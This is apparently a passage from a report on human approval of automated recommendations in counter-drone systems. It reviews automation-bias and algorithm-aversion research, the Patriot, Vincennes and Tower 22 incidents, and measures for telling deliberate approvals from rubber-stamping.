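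Airline pilots also work with automation that proposes an action and waits for their agreement. In *Management by consent in human-machine systems* (Olson and Sarter, 2001), 30 Boeing 757 pilots each flew eight simulated descents while responding to instructions from air traffic control. Every descent contained a conflict, in which either the instruction had incompatible goals or the aircraft's automation carried out the instruction inappropriately.

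The pilots often missed the conflicts and let the automation go ahead, especially under time pressure. They did worst when the fault was in how the automation carried out the instruction, and were most likely to miss such a fault when the automation did more than they expected. Olson and Sarter blamed poor feedback from the system and the pilots' difficulty in predicting what it would do next.

This differs from ignoring an instrument that shows the wrong engine on fire, because the pilots may not have understood what they were agreeing to. The same could easily happen with command software that assigns all its effectors together. An operator who approves an interceptor against one drone may not notice that the new plan also withdraws the gun assigned to another. The experiment is better evidence about unnoticed effects like this than about recognising a friendly drone, and its participants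 were professionals who knew their aircraft.

*Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook et al., 2024) reports a more recent simulation, in which people decided whether targets were enemies or civilians and whether to attack them from a drone. A robot then gave its opinion, disagreeing at random. When it disagreed, participants reversed their decisions in most cases and became much less accurate.

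People in that experiment gave their own answer before hearing the robot's. As the previous section described, answering first often reduces overreliance, but here it was clearly not enough. One reason may be that the task deliberately left people uncertain about what they had seen, and switching is reasonable for someone who is guessing and believes that the robot is not. The result therefore applies better to a distant, blurred object on a camera than to a clear picture of a bird. It concerns whether a target is hostile, not whether to use a gun or a jammer.

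None of these experiments tested the counter-drone task, in which an operator sees a wrong effector recommended against a drone and has seconds to refuse it. Across the experiments, people often accepted wrong advice when they could have known better. The rate changed with the form of the advice, its reliability and how hard it was to check, so a base cannot take a percentage from these results to predict how often its own operators would accept a wrong recommendation.

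### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

The best-documented military case involves Patriot, the US Army's air and missile defence system. In semi-automatic mode, Patriot fires only if the operator approves, while in automatic mode it fires unless the operator vetoes it. Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita (2024) note in *AI Safety and Automation Bias* that Army guidance from 2002 made automatic mode the default. According to the guidance, crews have very little time to decide about a ballistic missile.

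On 22 March 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, a Patriot battery shot down a British Tornado, killing both crew members. The software had classified the aircraft as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars such as Patriot's. According to the UK Ministry of Defence, the system sent the aircraft an electronic request to identify itself and got no reply. The track then met all the criteria, and the Patriot crew launched a missile in self-defence. FlightGlobal (2004) reported that the Tornado's identification equipment had probably lost power, although it appeared to the aircrew to be working normally.

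FlightGlobal also reported that the battery was in "autonomous mode" because of its communications suite. This seems to mean that it was operating without its normal links to other units, rather than firing by itself, since the British summary says that the crew fired the missile. A person therefore approved this shot. Kahn and colleagues confirm that in some of the 2003 incidents Patriot was in semi-automatic mode and an operator approved an engagement against a misidentified track.

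The crew had about one minute to decide, according to paragraphs from the Royal Air Force inquiry that a user posted on a pilots' forum under the title *Gulf Tornado BOI Published*. Americans for Responsible Innovation gives a figure of less than ten seconds in its argument for a five-second minimum. The inquiry's figure deserves more weight because its members worked with the American investigators and had the aircraft's data recorder. They also thought that if the crew had waited, the software would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. The crew already had a minute, so a legal minimum of five seconds would have made no difference, but a reason to use that minute might have saved the Tornado.

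The inquiry found that Patriot crews were trained to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. According to an Army briefing quoted in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003), the officers controlling Patriot's fire had trained mainly against ballistic missiles for 12 years, and their skill at keeping track of friendly and enemy aircraft had declined as a result.

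Whether the crew showed automation bias is less clear. Jovchevski and colleagues cite the shootdowns as an example of it, saying that operators followed the software's classification although they had seen errors in some of its displays. If this crew had seen such errors, they had a reason to doubt the label. But the American investigation concluded that they fired in perceived self-defence and followed existing procedures, according to *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004). Caplin (2004), a British defence minister, told Parliament that the contributory factors included the Tornado's failed identification equipment, the wide criteria for classifying a target as an anti-radiation missile, and the weak rules of engagement. On this evidence, obedience to a bad procedure explains the decision to fire at least as much as individual bias does.

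A more sceptical procedure might have produced the same result. Kahn and colleagues quote a 1991 training manual for Aegis, a similar system on US Navy ships. The manual warned that identification equipment might be faulty and told crews to have aircraft look at the contact. But if time was short and no correct reply came, crews had to assume the contact was an enemy.

In April a Patriot shot down an American F/A-18 fighter and killed its pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White. In another incident, a Patriot battery mistakenly tracked an American fighter, which then attacked the battery's radar. Fox News reported that Patriots appeared to have shot down nine Iraqi missiles during the invasion. Two of their 11 apparent kills, or 18%, were therefore friendly aircraft.

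The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the Pentagon, reviewed Patriot's performance. SpaceNews reported that the board concluded the system had too much autonomy and its operators should have had a greater role in choosing targets. The board also criticised poor identification equipment and the failure to combine Patriot's radar data with data from other sensors. Kahn and colleagues add that it faulted the displays, the software and the way the Army operated the system. Arms Control Wonk's *Patriot Performance in Iraq* notes that the board said it was "puzzled" that the long-standing identification problem had never attracted enough support for a robust fix.

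Giving operators a greater role would not have been enough if their training stayed the same. Kahn and colleagues report criticism that air-defence training consisted of rote drills and gave crews too little practice in judgement. Hawley (2017), an engineering psychologist with more than 35 years of work on Patriot and similar systems, concluded in *Patriot Wars* that an automated system with a poorly trained crew is in practice fully automated. He also concluded that people are bad at monitoring a machine for long periods and then intervening at the right moment. Both problems remain when the software requires an operator to press a consent button.

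Patriot resembles a counter-drone console in that the software labels the object, the operator has little time, and the information that would clear a friendly aircraft may come from somewhere else. The consequences of an error usually differ, because a mistaken shot at a drone does not kill a pilot. A Patriot crew that believes a missile is flying at its own radar also has a stronger motive to fire than an operator watching a small quadcopter.

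A missing reply to an electronic identification request is weaker evidence that a small drone is hostile than it was for the Tornado. Military aircraft normally answer such requests, so the missing reply gave the Patriot crew some reason for suspicion. Many small drones, friendly or hostile, carry no transponder. If a base included a missing reply in its criteria for a hostile drone, the police drone would fit the criteria as well as the attacker's, and an operator who approved the shot would again be following procedure.

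## Rejecting or overlooking a right recommendation

An operator can also refuse a correct recommendation. Suppose the software labels a quadcopter hostile and recommends the gun, and the quadcopter is carrying a grenade. The operator refuses because the last five tracks labeled hostile were gulls, and the drone gets through.

*Algorithm aversion* means rejecting automated advice that is right, or that is more reliable than one's own judgement. A rejection can meet one of these conditions without meeting the other. Suppose an operator alone classifies 80% of tracks correctly and the software classifies 95% correctly. If the operator overrules the software at every disagreement, they will be right only 80% of the time, although some of those refusals will be correct. Refusing a right recommendation can be sensible if the camera picture was misleading.

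Overlooking a recommendation is a different problem from rejecting one, because an operator cannot distrust a recommendation they never noticed. Under approval by consent, no weapon fires in either case.

These errors get less attention than automation bias. Kahn and colleagues, who ran the 2026 experiment with West Point cadets, suggest this is because AI systems tend to make plausible errors that are easy to accept, and because people blame harmful actions more than equally harmful inaction. That tendency to excuse inaction is a poor guide for defending a base, where a drone that an operator declines to shoot may hit sleeping soldiers.

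### How false alarms lead operators to discount warnings

Drone radars set to high sensitivity produce many false alarms by design. Suppose such a radar alerts on 99% of attack drones and 2% of harmless objects, and that 1,000 harmless objects pass for every attack drone. It will raise about 20 false alerts for each attack drone, so about one alert in 21 will be real.

Every alert may still be worth checking if a missed attack would do enough harm. But checking doesn't seem worth the time to an operator who nearly always finds a bird.

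A less sensitive detector can therefore stop more drones. Suppose a stricter setting detects 95% of attack drones and raises false alerts for only 0.5% of harmless objects, so that about one alert in six is real. If operators acted on 60% of real alerts at the sensitive setting, they would respond to 59% of attacks. If they acted on 90% at the strict setting, they would respond to 86%. The response rates are invented to illustrate why a buyer cannot judge a detector by its detection rate alone.

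Researchers distinguish *compliance*, acting when the automation gives an alert, from *reliance*, holding back when it gives none. *Automation reliability in unmanned aerial vehicle control* (2006) describes two experiments in which people flew a simulated drone, searched for targets and monitored the aircraft's systems. The experiments built on earlier evidence that false alarms reduce compliance, while missed events reduce reliance.

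False alarms are usually more noticeable than misses, which complicates this evidence. Jackson, Sato and colleagues (2026) made the two equally noticeable in *Automation error bias, trust, and dependence behaviors*. Their 68 participants monitored drones using a collision-avoidance aid that was prone either to false alarms or to misses. Participants complied more with the miss-prone aid and relied more on the aid prone to false alarms. Their trust fell by similar amounts with both.

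At a counter-drone console, the same pattern would look like this:

| Software's usual error | When it recommends a weapon | When it shows nothing |
|---|---|---|
| False alarms | The operator is more likely to refuse, even if the recommendation is right | The operator is more likely to assume that no drone is coming |
| Misses | The operator is more likely to approve | The operator is more likely to keep searching |

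Both groups of operators might report similar trust in the software, so asking them about it would not reliably tell them apart. This fits the earlier finding that US Army aviators' stated trust did not predict how much they used automation.

The size of the effect at a real console is uncertain. Yamani, who also worked on the 2026 experiment, acknowledged in *The Interacting Roles of Attention Allocation and Trust* (2025) that previous experiments had used error rates of about 30%, which is unrealistically high for the highly automated civilian aircraft discussed there. More than 30% of the alerts from a sensitive drone radar near a gull colony could easily be false. But people may be slower to act on an alert that calls for gunfire than on a collision alert that calls for a change of course.

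### The West Point experiment

Kahn and colleagues provide the best direct comparison of the two errors in a military group. In May 2025 they gave an aircraft-recognition task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, and compared the results with those of 702 civilians from nine countries who had done the same task in 2022. The civilians were all 25 or younger and had attended university.

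Participants had to decide whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile from the taper of its wings, the shape of its wing tips and the shape of its tail. After five practice rounds with feedback, they classified ten aircraft, with 7 or 10 seconds for each. In the five easier rounds, they could see enough to find the right answer. In some of the harder ones, one of the three features was hidden.

After most answers, participants received advice from what they believed was an AI or a human analyst. The advice was right or wrong at random. Participants also read either that the adviser had "undergone extensive testing and training" or that it was still being tested. They could then keep or change their answer.

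The main results cover only AI advice in the easier rounds. The percentages in the second and third rows are shares of all the trials in the first row.

| | Cadets | Civilians |
|---|---|---|
| Trials | 516 | 1,592 |
| Switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice | 20 (3.9%) | 143 (9.0%) |
| Did not switch when the AI's advice was right | 229 (44.4%) | 718 (45.1%) |
| Adjusted chance of following the advice when it was wrong | 8.3% | 18.2% |

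The 3.9% and the 8.3% describe almost the same behaviour. The 3.9% is 20 switches out of all 516 cadet trials, including those with right advice. About half the advice was wrong, so the 20 switches are roughly 8% of the trials in which a cadet could have followed wrong advice. The 8.3% comes from a statistical model of the wrong-advice trials only, which adjusts for age, sex, practice score, and knowledge of and attitudes towards AI. It is the better estimate of how often a cadet would accept a wrong recommendation in this task.

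Kahn and colleagues' 44.4% rate of "algorithm aversion" warrants more caution, as does their conclusion that people rejected right advice much more often than they accepted wrong advice. They counted advice as followed only if the participant switched answers, so someone who had already given the right answer and kept it when the AI agreed would count as having rejected the advice.

The number of trials suggests that the 44.4% does include such people. With 236 cadets, five easier rounds each and AI advice in four of the nine conditions, there should be about 524 trials, and the paper reports 516. Since the advice was right or wrong at random, it should have contradicted the cadet's first answer about half the time. Leaving out the trials where they agreed would have reduced the total to about 260.

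The cadets' practice scores can be used to estimate an upper limit on real rejections. The cadets got 77% of their practice rounds right. If they did as well in the easier timed rounds, their first answer was wrong in only about 60 of the roughly 258 trials with right advice. If they refused the advice in all 60 of those trials, real rejections would make up about 12% of all 516 trials. Time pressure probably made their first answers worse, which would raise the limit but is unlikely to raise it to 44%.

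The same problem makes it hard to compare the two groups. Kahn and colleagues expected cadets to show less algorithm aversion than civilians but found almost identical rates. Cadets were probably right more often to begin with, so a larger share of their unchanged answers may have been cases of agreement. The two groups could therefore differ in algorithm aversion despite the similar rates.

The finding that cadets accepted wrong advice less often is more solid, but the reason is uncertain. Civilians got only 52% of the practice rounds right, hardly better than guessing between two answers, and people who are guessing have good reason to take advice. The statistical model adjusts for practice scores, but five rounds are a rough measure of skill. The cadets were all volunteers from one American academy, and fewer than half of those invited completed the survey. AI tools had also become much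 more familiar in the three years between the surveys. Military training may explain part of the difference, but this comparison cannot isolate its effect.

Cadets responded sensibly to information about the adviser's testing. Across the experiment, they switched in 8.5% of cases when they read that the adviser had been tested extensively and in 4.6% when they read that testing was still under way. Whether the adviser was human or an AI made little difference.

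Declining to switch to the AI's answer is a rough measure of distrust, because a participant who keeps a wrong answer may instead feel sure of it or not want to reconsider it. At a console, the software usually gives its answer first, so the same reluctance to reconsider could lead an operator to approve the recommendation.

The experiment also could not measure omission errors. Participants had to classify every aircraft before they saw any advice, and when no advice came they could not revise their answer. They could not miss an aircraft altogether, as an operator with several monitors might.

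### Does knowing more about AI help?

The civilians came from a larger study of 9,000 adults. In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) scored each person's background in AI by combining knowledge, familiarity and experience. They estimated that people with the lowest scores had a 20% chance of changing their answer after AI advice. The chance was 25% for people with moderate scores and 16% for those with the highest.

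Horowitz and Kahn interpret this as a version of the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate their understanding. In their view, novices are somewhat averse to AI, people with a little knowledge rely on it too much, and the best informed rely on it about as much as they should.

Switching rates alone cannot distinguish aversion from good judgement. The best-informed people changed their answers even less often than the novices, yet this is interpreted as good judgement in them and aversion in the novices. A better test is whether people switched at the right times, and there is some evidence that the better-informed did. Among people who had done badly in practice, the share of switches that corrected a mistake rose from about 50% to nearly 70% as their AI background increased.

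There were also few people at the top of the scale, since only 25 of the 9,000 answered both questions about AI correctly. The results give a base some reason to worry about an operator who has had one short briefing on AI, but they do not show how much more training would be enough.

People who got every practice round right changed their answers after AI advice 18% of the time, compared with more than 25% for those who got none right. A skilled operator may therefore reject more wrong recommendations but also more right ones, particularly if the software is better than the operator at recognising unfamiliar drones.

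### USS Vincennes, 1988

On 3 July 1988 the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Persian Gulf, killing all 290 people on board. The ship was fighting Iranian gunboats when the airliner took off from Bandar Abbas, an airfield that civilian and military aircraft shared. The ship's missiles hit the plane seven minutes later.

The crew had told their captain that the aircraft was an Iranian F-14 fighter descending towards the ship. But data from the ship's Aegis combat system showed it climbing steadily and transmitting only a civilian identification code, according to the Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988).

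Rear Admiral William Fogarty, who led the investigation, traced the F-14 label to a separate identification device. An operator had selected the airliner as it left the airfield, but for almost 90 seconds the device kept receiving signals from the area around the runway, and it probably picked up a military aircraft on the ground. Another operator then labeled the airliner's track "F-14" on the large display, where anyone looking at it would have taken a colleague's mistake for information from the system.

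The false reports of a descent are harder to explain, because the sailor who made them had a readout that would have shown the aircraft climbing. Navy medical specialists suggested "scenario fulfillment", in which a person who is convinced of a story unconsciously distorts the evidence to fit it. Fogarty also thought the sailor might have confused altitude with range, since the range was falling. The captain's air-defence adviser passed on the reports without looking at his own readout. He later said he had no reason to doubt the people giving them.

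In their 2024 paper on automation bias, Kahn and colleagues contrast the shootdown with the Patriot incidents. They argue that the Navy's training favoured human judgement over automation, and that Aegis identified the aircraft as civilian but the crew failed to recognise this. The later West Point paper makes the stronger claim that the crew rejected a correct identification.

The official investigation does not support that description. Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, wrote in his endorsement that nobody had ever advertised Aegis as able to identify the type of aircraft it was tracking. An operator first labeled the airliner "unknown, assumed enemy". Aegis supplied the correct altitude and code, but the crew had to interpret them, and the investigation describes no recommendation to hold fire.

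The case is therefore weak evidence of algorithm aversion. Nothing in the investigation suggests that the crew considered the system's data and decided to distrust it. They trusted one another's spoken reports and did not check the data. A counter-drone operator could do the same if a colleague shouted that a drone was diving at the fuel store while the screen showed it flying away.

It is also uncertain whether checking would have saved the airliner. Fogarty thought that the captain might not have fired if he had relied only on the system's information. General George Crist, who headed US Central Command, thought that the last report of a descent might have been pivotal. Crowe disagreed, because the aircraft had taken off from a military airfield, was heading for the ship and had not answered warnings. One officer called out that it might be a commercial aircraft, and the captain raised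 a hand to acknowledge this.

The captain had only about three minutes and 40 seconds between learning of the possible threat and deciding to fire. That was longer than in most of the earlier drone examples, but he was directing the fight against the gunboats for much of it. Crist estimated that he really had less than a minute to decide.

### Tower 22, 2024

The crew at Tower 22, an American outpost in Jordan, failed to act on a real contact. On 28 January 2024 a drone hit the living quarters, killing three soldiers and wounding more than 70. The Washington Post (2025) obtained the Army's investigation, which concluded that the attack was most likely preventable.

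About 90 minutes before the strike, the base received an intelligence report that militias were discussing an attack, and the second-in-command told the watch team to stay vigilant. At 5:30 in the morning, the team was watching an American drone return from a flight. A minute later, an unknown object appeared on the screen, approaching from the south, but the team and its surveillance camera were still following the American drone as it came in to land. Nobody assessed the object as a threat or ordered the base to take cover. The object was an attack drone, and it struck at 5:35.

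Accounts of the attack changed during the investigation. Officials at first said that the defenders had mistaken the attacking drone for the returning American one. UAS Vision reported preliminary findings that appeared to undermine this, including the military's belief that the drone had flown too low for the base to detect. Army investigators later found that an object had appeared on the radar, and they blamed the crew for failing to assess it.

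Crew members told investigators that they had not seen the drone on their screens. They described two other objects that they had taken for birds or judged too far away to matter. One would expect this from people whose radar often shows birds, but the published account does not give the number of false alarms they had dealt with, so it cannot show that false alarms caused the mistake.

Several other explanations have better support. Investigators cited cumulative exhaustion among the night crew, which worked 12-hour shifts. The radars did not classify objects as drones. An enlisted leader, rather than an officer, was in charge, and the crew did not feel fully empowered to make important decisions. Investigators also called the base's battle drills inadequate. The Army later shortened the night shift to eight hours, assigned more leaders to the base and increased training.

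Tower 22 resembles an omission error, since the equipment showed a contact without warning that it was dangerous, and the crew did not investigate. It is not a case of algorithm aversion, because the crew had no recommendation to approve or refuse. Four minutes would have been a long time to decide compared with the earlier examples, but more time would not have helped unless something had drawn the crew's attention away from the friendly drone.

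It is also uncertain whether the crew could have stopped the attack. Commanders had denied the base's requests for a radar that could detect drones better and a system that could shoot them down, so its only counter-drone defences were electronic. But the crew could have ordered everyone to take cover without knowing whether jamming would work or being sure that the object was hostile. A mistaken order would have woken about 350 people, which is a small harm compared with a mistaken shot. If such orders came every night, though, the soldiers might start to ignore them, just as operators learn to ignore false alerts.

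Command software might have helped by flagging the second track, but an approval step would still have depended on the crew's attention. If the software had recommended jamming the unknown drone, a crew absorbed in the landing could have overlooked the recommendation. Under approval by consent, the jammer would then have stayed off. Under approval by veto, it would have switched on automatically, possibly disrupting the American drone as it came in to land.

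A deadlier strike followed on 1 March 2026, when an Iranian drone killed six American soldiers at Port Shuaiba in Kuwait. In August, US Senator Baldwin (2026) wrote to the head of Central Command about the military's investigation. By then, the Army had reportedly shared its initial findings with the soldiers' families. Those findings could help establish whether the defenders had no warning or failed to act on one.

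## Telling a deliberate approval from a rubber stamp

An operator can avoid rejecting right recommendations by approving all of them, or avoid accepting wrong ones by refusing all of them, without judging any of them. A deliberate approval, as defined earlier, is one that contrary evidence would probably have prevented. *Rubber-stamping* means approving regardless of whether the recommendation is right. Both definitions depend on what the operator would have done in a different situation, so watching one approval rarely shows which kind it was.

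A five-second minimum for approvals can exclude a deliberate approval and admit a rubber stamp. Suppose an experienced operator glances at the camera picture, recognises a quadcopter carrying a grenade and approves the gun after one second. If police markings would have stopped this operator just as quickly, the approval reflects a deliberate judgment that the drone is hostile. A novice who spends ten seconds on the same recommendation, reading the label twice and watching the countdown, is rubber-stamping if they never look at the camera picture and would have approved a shot at a police drone too.

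A third operator has approved 300 recommendations in a row, all of them correct. This operator may have compared the label with the camera picture every time, or may have stopped looking after the first week. The log would be the same in both cases, and only a wrong recommendation could reveal the difference. The perfect record is also weaker evidence of the software's reliability than it seems, because software that is wrong 1% of the time would still have about a 1 in 20 chance of making 300 correct recommendations in a row.

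The third operator may also have sensibly decided that checking such reliable software isn't worthwhile. Under the definition, this is still rubber-stamping. The software is making the decision, so the base should not count the approval as a second opinion.

A deliberate approval is not always useful. The EU's data protection supervisor, EDPS (2025), calls human oversight effective when it has a tangible, positive impact on outcomes. In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) similarly judge oversight by how much it reduces the likelihood and severity of harm. They note that catching errors depends on whether the errors are detectable, whether the person can detect them and whether the available interventions work. The mistake at Fort Hancock may not have been detectable from the console.

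### Why agreement rates mislead

The easiest figure to get from a console's log is how often the operator agrees with the software. Suppose the software makes 400 recommendations, of which 20 are wrong. One operator approves all 400. A second refuses 12 of the 20 wrong ones and 19 of the 380 right ones. A third refuses 31 of the 400 at random.

| | Approves all | Refuses selectively | Refuses 31 at random |
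|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong recommendations refused, out of 20 | 0 | 12 | 1.6 on average |
| Right recommendations refused, out of 380 | 0 | 19 | 29.4 on average |
| Agreement with the software | 100% | 92% | 92% |
| Correct decisions | 95% | 93% | 88% |

The operator who catches most of the errors and the one who refuses at random have the same agreement rate. Overall accuracy is also a poor guide, because the operator who approves everything scores highest.

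The selective operator's refusals prevent 12 wrong engagements but let through 19 drones that the operator should have stopped. They therefore reduce the total harm only if a wrong engagement does more than about 1.6 times (19/12) as much harm as a wrong refusal. Jamming a hobbyist's drone probably does less harm than letting a grenade through, so for that jammer the base would be better off with the operator who approves everything. Firing a gun across a busy road could easily do more harm than letting the grenade through.

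The figure of 1.6 assumes that every refusal is final. Suppose the software repeats its recommendation, the operator looks again, and the base still stops four in five of the wrongly refused drones. On average, 3.8 of the 19 then get through, and *k* needs to be only about 0.3. A second look also gives the operator another chance to approve a wrong recommendation. If the operator approves three of the 12 wrong recommendations this time, the threshold for *k* rises to about 0.4. In the earlier example with a 24-second window, a refusal after 5 seconds leaves time for a second look, but a refusal after 23 seconds is final for the interceptor.

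An operator's agreement with a recommendation also doesn't show whether they relied on it, a problem that complicated the West Point results too. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) points out that nobody can infer reliance when a person's first answer matches the advice. A counter-drone console normally doesn't record a first answer made independently of the recommendation.

### Sensitivity and bias

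Signal detection theory separates how well people tell two things apart from how readily they give one answer. Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, applied it to people who oversee AI. For a counter-drone operator, let *H* be the share of wrong recommendations that the operator refuses and *F* the share of right ones. The two measures are:

$$d' = \Phi^{-1}(H) - \Phi^{-1}(F), \qquad c = -\tfrac{1}{2}\left[\Phi^{-1}(H) + \Phi^{-1}(F)\right]$$

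The function Φ⁻¹ converts a proportion into a position on the bell curve, so that 50% becomes 0 and 5% becomes −1.64. *Sensitivity*, written *d′*, is zero for someone who refuses right and wrong recommendations equally often, as the operator who refuses at random does. *Response bias*, written *c*, is positive for someone who leans towards approving. The selective operator has an *H* of 0.6 and an *F* of 0.05, which gives a sensitivity of 1.9 and a bias of 0.7.

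*Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) illustrates why both shares are necessary. It combined ten datasets on tasks such as diagnosing skin cancer and spotting faked videos. When people's first answer conflicted with an AI's advice, they rejected the advice 80% of the time if it was wrong, but also 66% of the time if it was right. Putting those averages into the formula gives a sensitivity of only about 0.4, so most of the apparent vigilance was a habit of keeping the first answer.

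An operator can have good reason to lean towards approval. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) gives a formula for the best threshold for refusing a recommendation, which depends on how common errors are and what each outcome is worth. In the example, right recommendations outnumber wrong ones by 19 to 1. The operator should refuse only when the evidence is at least 19/*k* times as likely to appear with a wrong recommendation as with a right one, where *k* is how many times as much harm a wrong engagement does as a wrong refusal. The selective operator's threshold is about 3.7, which would be ideal if *k* were about 5.

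The formulas give no finite result for an operator who approves everything, because Φ⁻¹ of zero is minus infinity. The usual correction adds half to each count of refusals and one to each total. Applied to 20 wrong and 380 right recommendations, it gives this operator a sensitivity of about 1.0, even though their responses didn't distinguish wrong recommendations from right ones. The score comes entirely from the unequal totals, and with 20 of each it would be zero. Reports of a sensitivity score should therefore include the raw counts.

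Benk and Miller (2026), in *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, found a change in bias that an accuracy score would have missed. They asked 290 people online to decide whether a set of 16 words contained a given theme. Participants who received recommendations from an AI that was right 70% of the time were about as accurate and as sensitive as those without AI help, but they needed less evidence to decide that the theme was there. Participants who knew more about the task had higher sensitivity, but their knowledge made no difference to how much evidence they needed. If the same happened at a console, operators could begin to shoot at more harmless objects and miss fewer hostile ones while their accuracy stayed the same.

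### Planting wrong recommendations

Real operations produce few wrong recommendations, and investigators may never learn which ones were wrong. Testers can instead plant known wrong recommendations in a drill.

*Effects of Human-Machine Interface Recommendation Accuracy on Trust* (Scielzo and Lin, 2025) reports an F-16 simulator experiment with 28 participants, half of them military pilots. Each participant flew four missions with five tracks in each, and had to attack real targets and ignore decoys. The software combined data from several drones into a confidence score, and a score above 80% counted as a recommendation to attack. About half of the recommendations were wrong, and participants could check the score by opening each drone's sensor data.

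Scielzo and Lin measured how often participants followed the recommendations separately from how accurately they identified the tracks. Both measures were lower in the missions with mostly bad recommendations. The fall in accuracy shows that participants did not catch enough of the errors, which the fall in compliance alone would not have shown. The setting is closer to a counter-drone console than most, although software that was wrong half the time would make anyone suspicious. Participants also learned after each decision whether they had been right, and real operators often do not.

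The timing of planted errors also matters. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish the system's credibility, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Wrong suggestions cut the share of correct ratings from about 80% to 20% among inexperienced readers and 46% among very experienced ones. Testers who start with a run of correct recommendations can likewise see how an operator responds when software that has always been right makes an error.

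A planted error tests only whether the operator makes the checks that would catch that error. An operator who refuses to shoot at a clearly visible gull may still approve a gun that points at a road. Estimates from a small number of planted errors are also imprecise. If an operator refuses 12 of 20, the 95% confidence interval for the true refusal rate runs from about 39% to 78%, and with only five errors a tester would learn very little about that operator.

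### What operators looked at, and for how long

A console can log whether an operator opened the camera picture or the map before approving, and an eye tracker can record whether they looked at it. Neither method requires planted errors. *Automation bias in electronic prescribing* reports that people who check more sources make fewer commission errors. But it also reports cases of "looking-but-not-seeing", in which people opened enough information to reveal the error and still followed the advice.

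These records can therefore show rubber-stamping more reliably than deliberation. If the camera picture was the only evidence against a label and the operator never looked at it, the approval could not have depended on that evidence. An operator who did look may still have approved the weapon without considering what the picture showed. A base that rewarded operators for opening the picture would also teach them to open it without studying it.

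Response time is even easier to record, but it is weaker evidence. In Benk and Miller's experiment, people who explored the evidence without a recommendation took 48.5 seconds on average, while those who received only a recommendation took 28.9. The slower group's sensitivity was not significantly higher. Response time is more informative when a tester compares how long the same operator takes over right and wrong recommendations. An operator who takes two seconds over the right ones and six over the wrong ones has probably noticed something, even if they then approve. A very fast response can also show that the operator didn't make a check that takes longer, such as calling a neighbouring unit.

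### How much the operator's own information counted

Douer and Meyer (2018), in *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation*, proposed a measure of how much a person contributes to a joint decision. For a choice between engaging and holding fire, they define the person's responsibility as:

$$\text{responsibility} = \frac{H(X \mid Y)}{H(X)}$$

Here *X* is the operator's choice, *Y* is the software's classification, and *H* now stands for entropy, a measure of uncertainty. The denominator is an observer's uncertainty about the operator's choice, and the numerator is the uncertainty that remains once the observer knows the software's classification.

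Suppose the software recommends engaging 50 tracks and leaving another 50 alone. An operator who always follows it has a responsibility score of 0, because anyone who knows the recommendation also knows the choice. An operator who ignores it and tosses a coin scores 1, because knowing the recommendation doesn't help predict the choice. An operator who departs from it on five tracks in each group scores 0.47, whether all ten departures corrected errors or all ten introduced them.

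The measure therefore shows whether a person influenced the decision, but not whether that influence improved it. *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making* (Douer and Meyer, 2019) reports a laboratory test in which 60 students sorted rectangles by length with the help of an automated classifier. When the task was hard for the students and the classifier was accurate, their measured responsibility was 46%, compared with the 12% that ideal use of the classifier would have given them. Their sensitivity with the classifier's help was 2.0, below the 2.3 that the classifier achieved alone, so their extra influence made the decisions worse.

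A low score can also be appropriate. Douer and Meyer's 2018 paper applied the model to an operator who authorises or aborts weapon engagements. If the automation's sensitivity was more than twice the operator's, even an ideally rational operator's responsibility fell below 20%. Designers can use the calculation before building a console to identify designs in which a person could hardly affect the outcome. But it ignores time limits and assumes that the operator knows how good the software is.

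A counter-drone log must also include tracks that the software proposed to leave alone. If it contains only recommendations to engage, *Y* never varies and cannot reduce anyone's uncertainty. The selective operator and the random one would then both score 1, and the score of the operator who approves everything would be undefined (zero divided by zero).

*Quantifying Retrospective Human Responsibility in Intelligent Systems* (Douer and Meyer, 2023) added two measures for investigating a single incident. One estimates how much of the information behind a decision came from the person, and the other estimates how reasonable the decision was. In the paper's example, the system's warning alone implies a 72% chance of a real threat, the person's own observation alone implies 1%, and the two combined imply 8%. The person rejects the warning, but the threat turns out to be real. By these measures,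 the person's observation supplied 79% of the information, and rejecting the warning was entirely reasonable despite the bad result. Investigators of a missed drone could use this reasoning to avoid blaming an operator merely for being unlucky. The measures cannot show that an approval was deliberate, because they assume that the person combined the evidence rationally.

### The indicators proposed for counter-drone interfaces

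Doroftei and colleagues propose indicators designed for counter-drone consoles. An operator who approves everything unread could do well on all of them.

| Indicator | What it records | Result for an operator who approves everything unread |
|---|---|---|
| Time to acknowledge | Seconds from the alert to the operator's acknowledgement | Excellent |
| Time to camera tracking | Seconds from selecting a track to having a sensor on it | Excellent, even if the operator ignores the picture |
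| Time to verification | Seconds from the first alert to a decision of "benign" or "threat" | Excellent, even if the decision is wrong |
| False alarm rate | How well the interface and alert settings prevent overload | Unaffected by the operator's judgment |
| Continuity under load | How many tracks the interface handles before it becomes too slow | Unaffected by the operator's judgment |
| Completeness of the evidence bundle | Listed without a definition; presumably whether the screen gathers the relevant evidence in one place | Unaffected by whether the operator reads it |

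Time to verification comes closest to testing judgment, since it ends with a decision about the drone. Doroftei and colleagues call that decision "verified" but do not say that anyone checks it against the truth. An operator who wrongly labels a police drone a threat after four seconds would have a better time than one who takes 12 seconds to establish that it is harmless. The indicator also does not cover whether the gun was the right choice, only whether the operator judged the drone hostile.

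The indicators were meant to compare interfaces, and they are reasonable for that purpose because a slow camera handover uses up seconds that an operator could have spent checking. Doroftei and colleagues say the indicators distinguished between systems in trials, but they publish no figures. A buyer may mistake a fast verification time for proof of good decisions. Reporting the time only for correct decisions, along with the share of wrong ones, would remove much of that risk.

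### What a test programme would need to add

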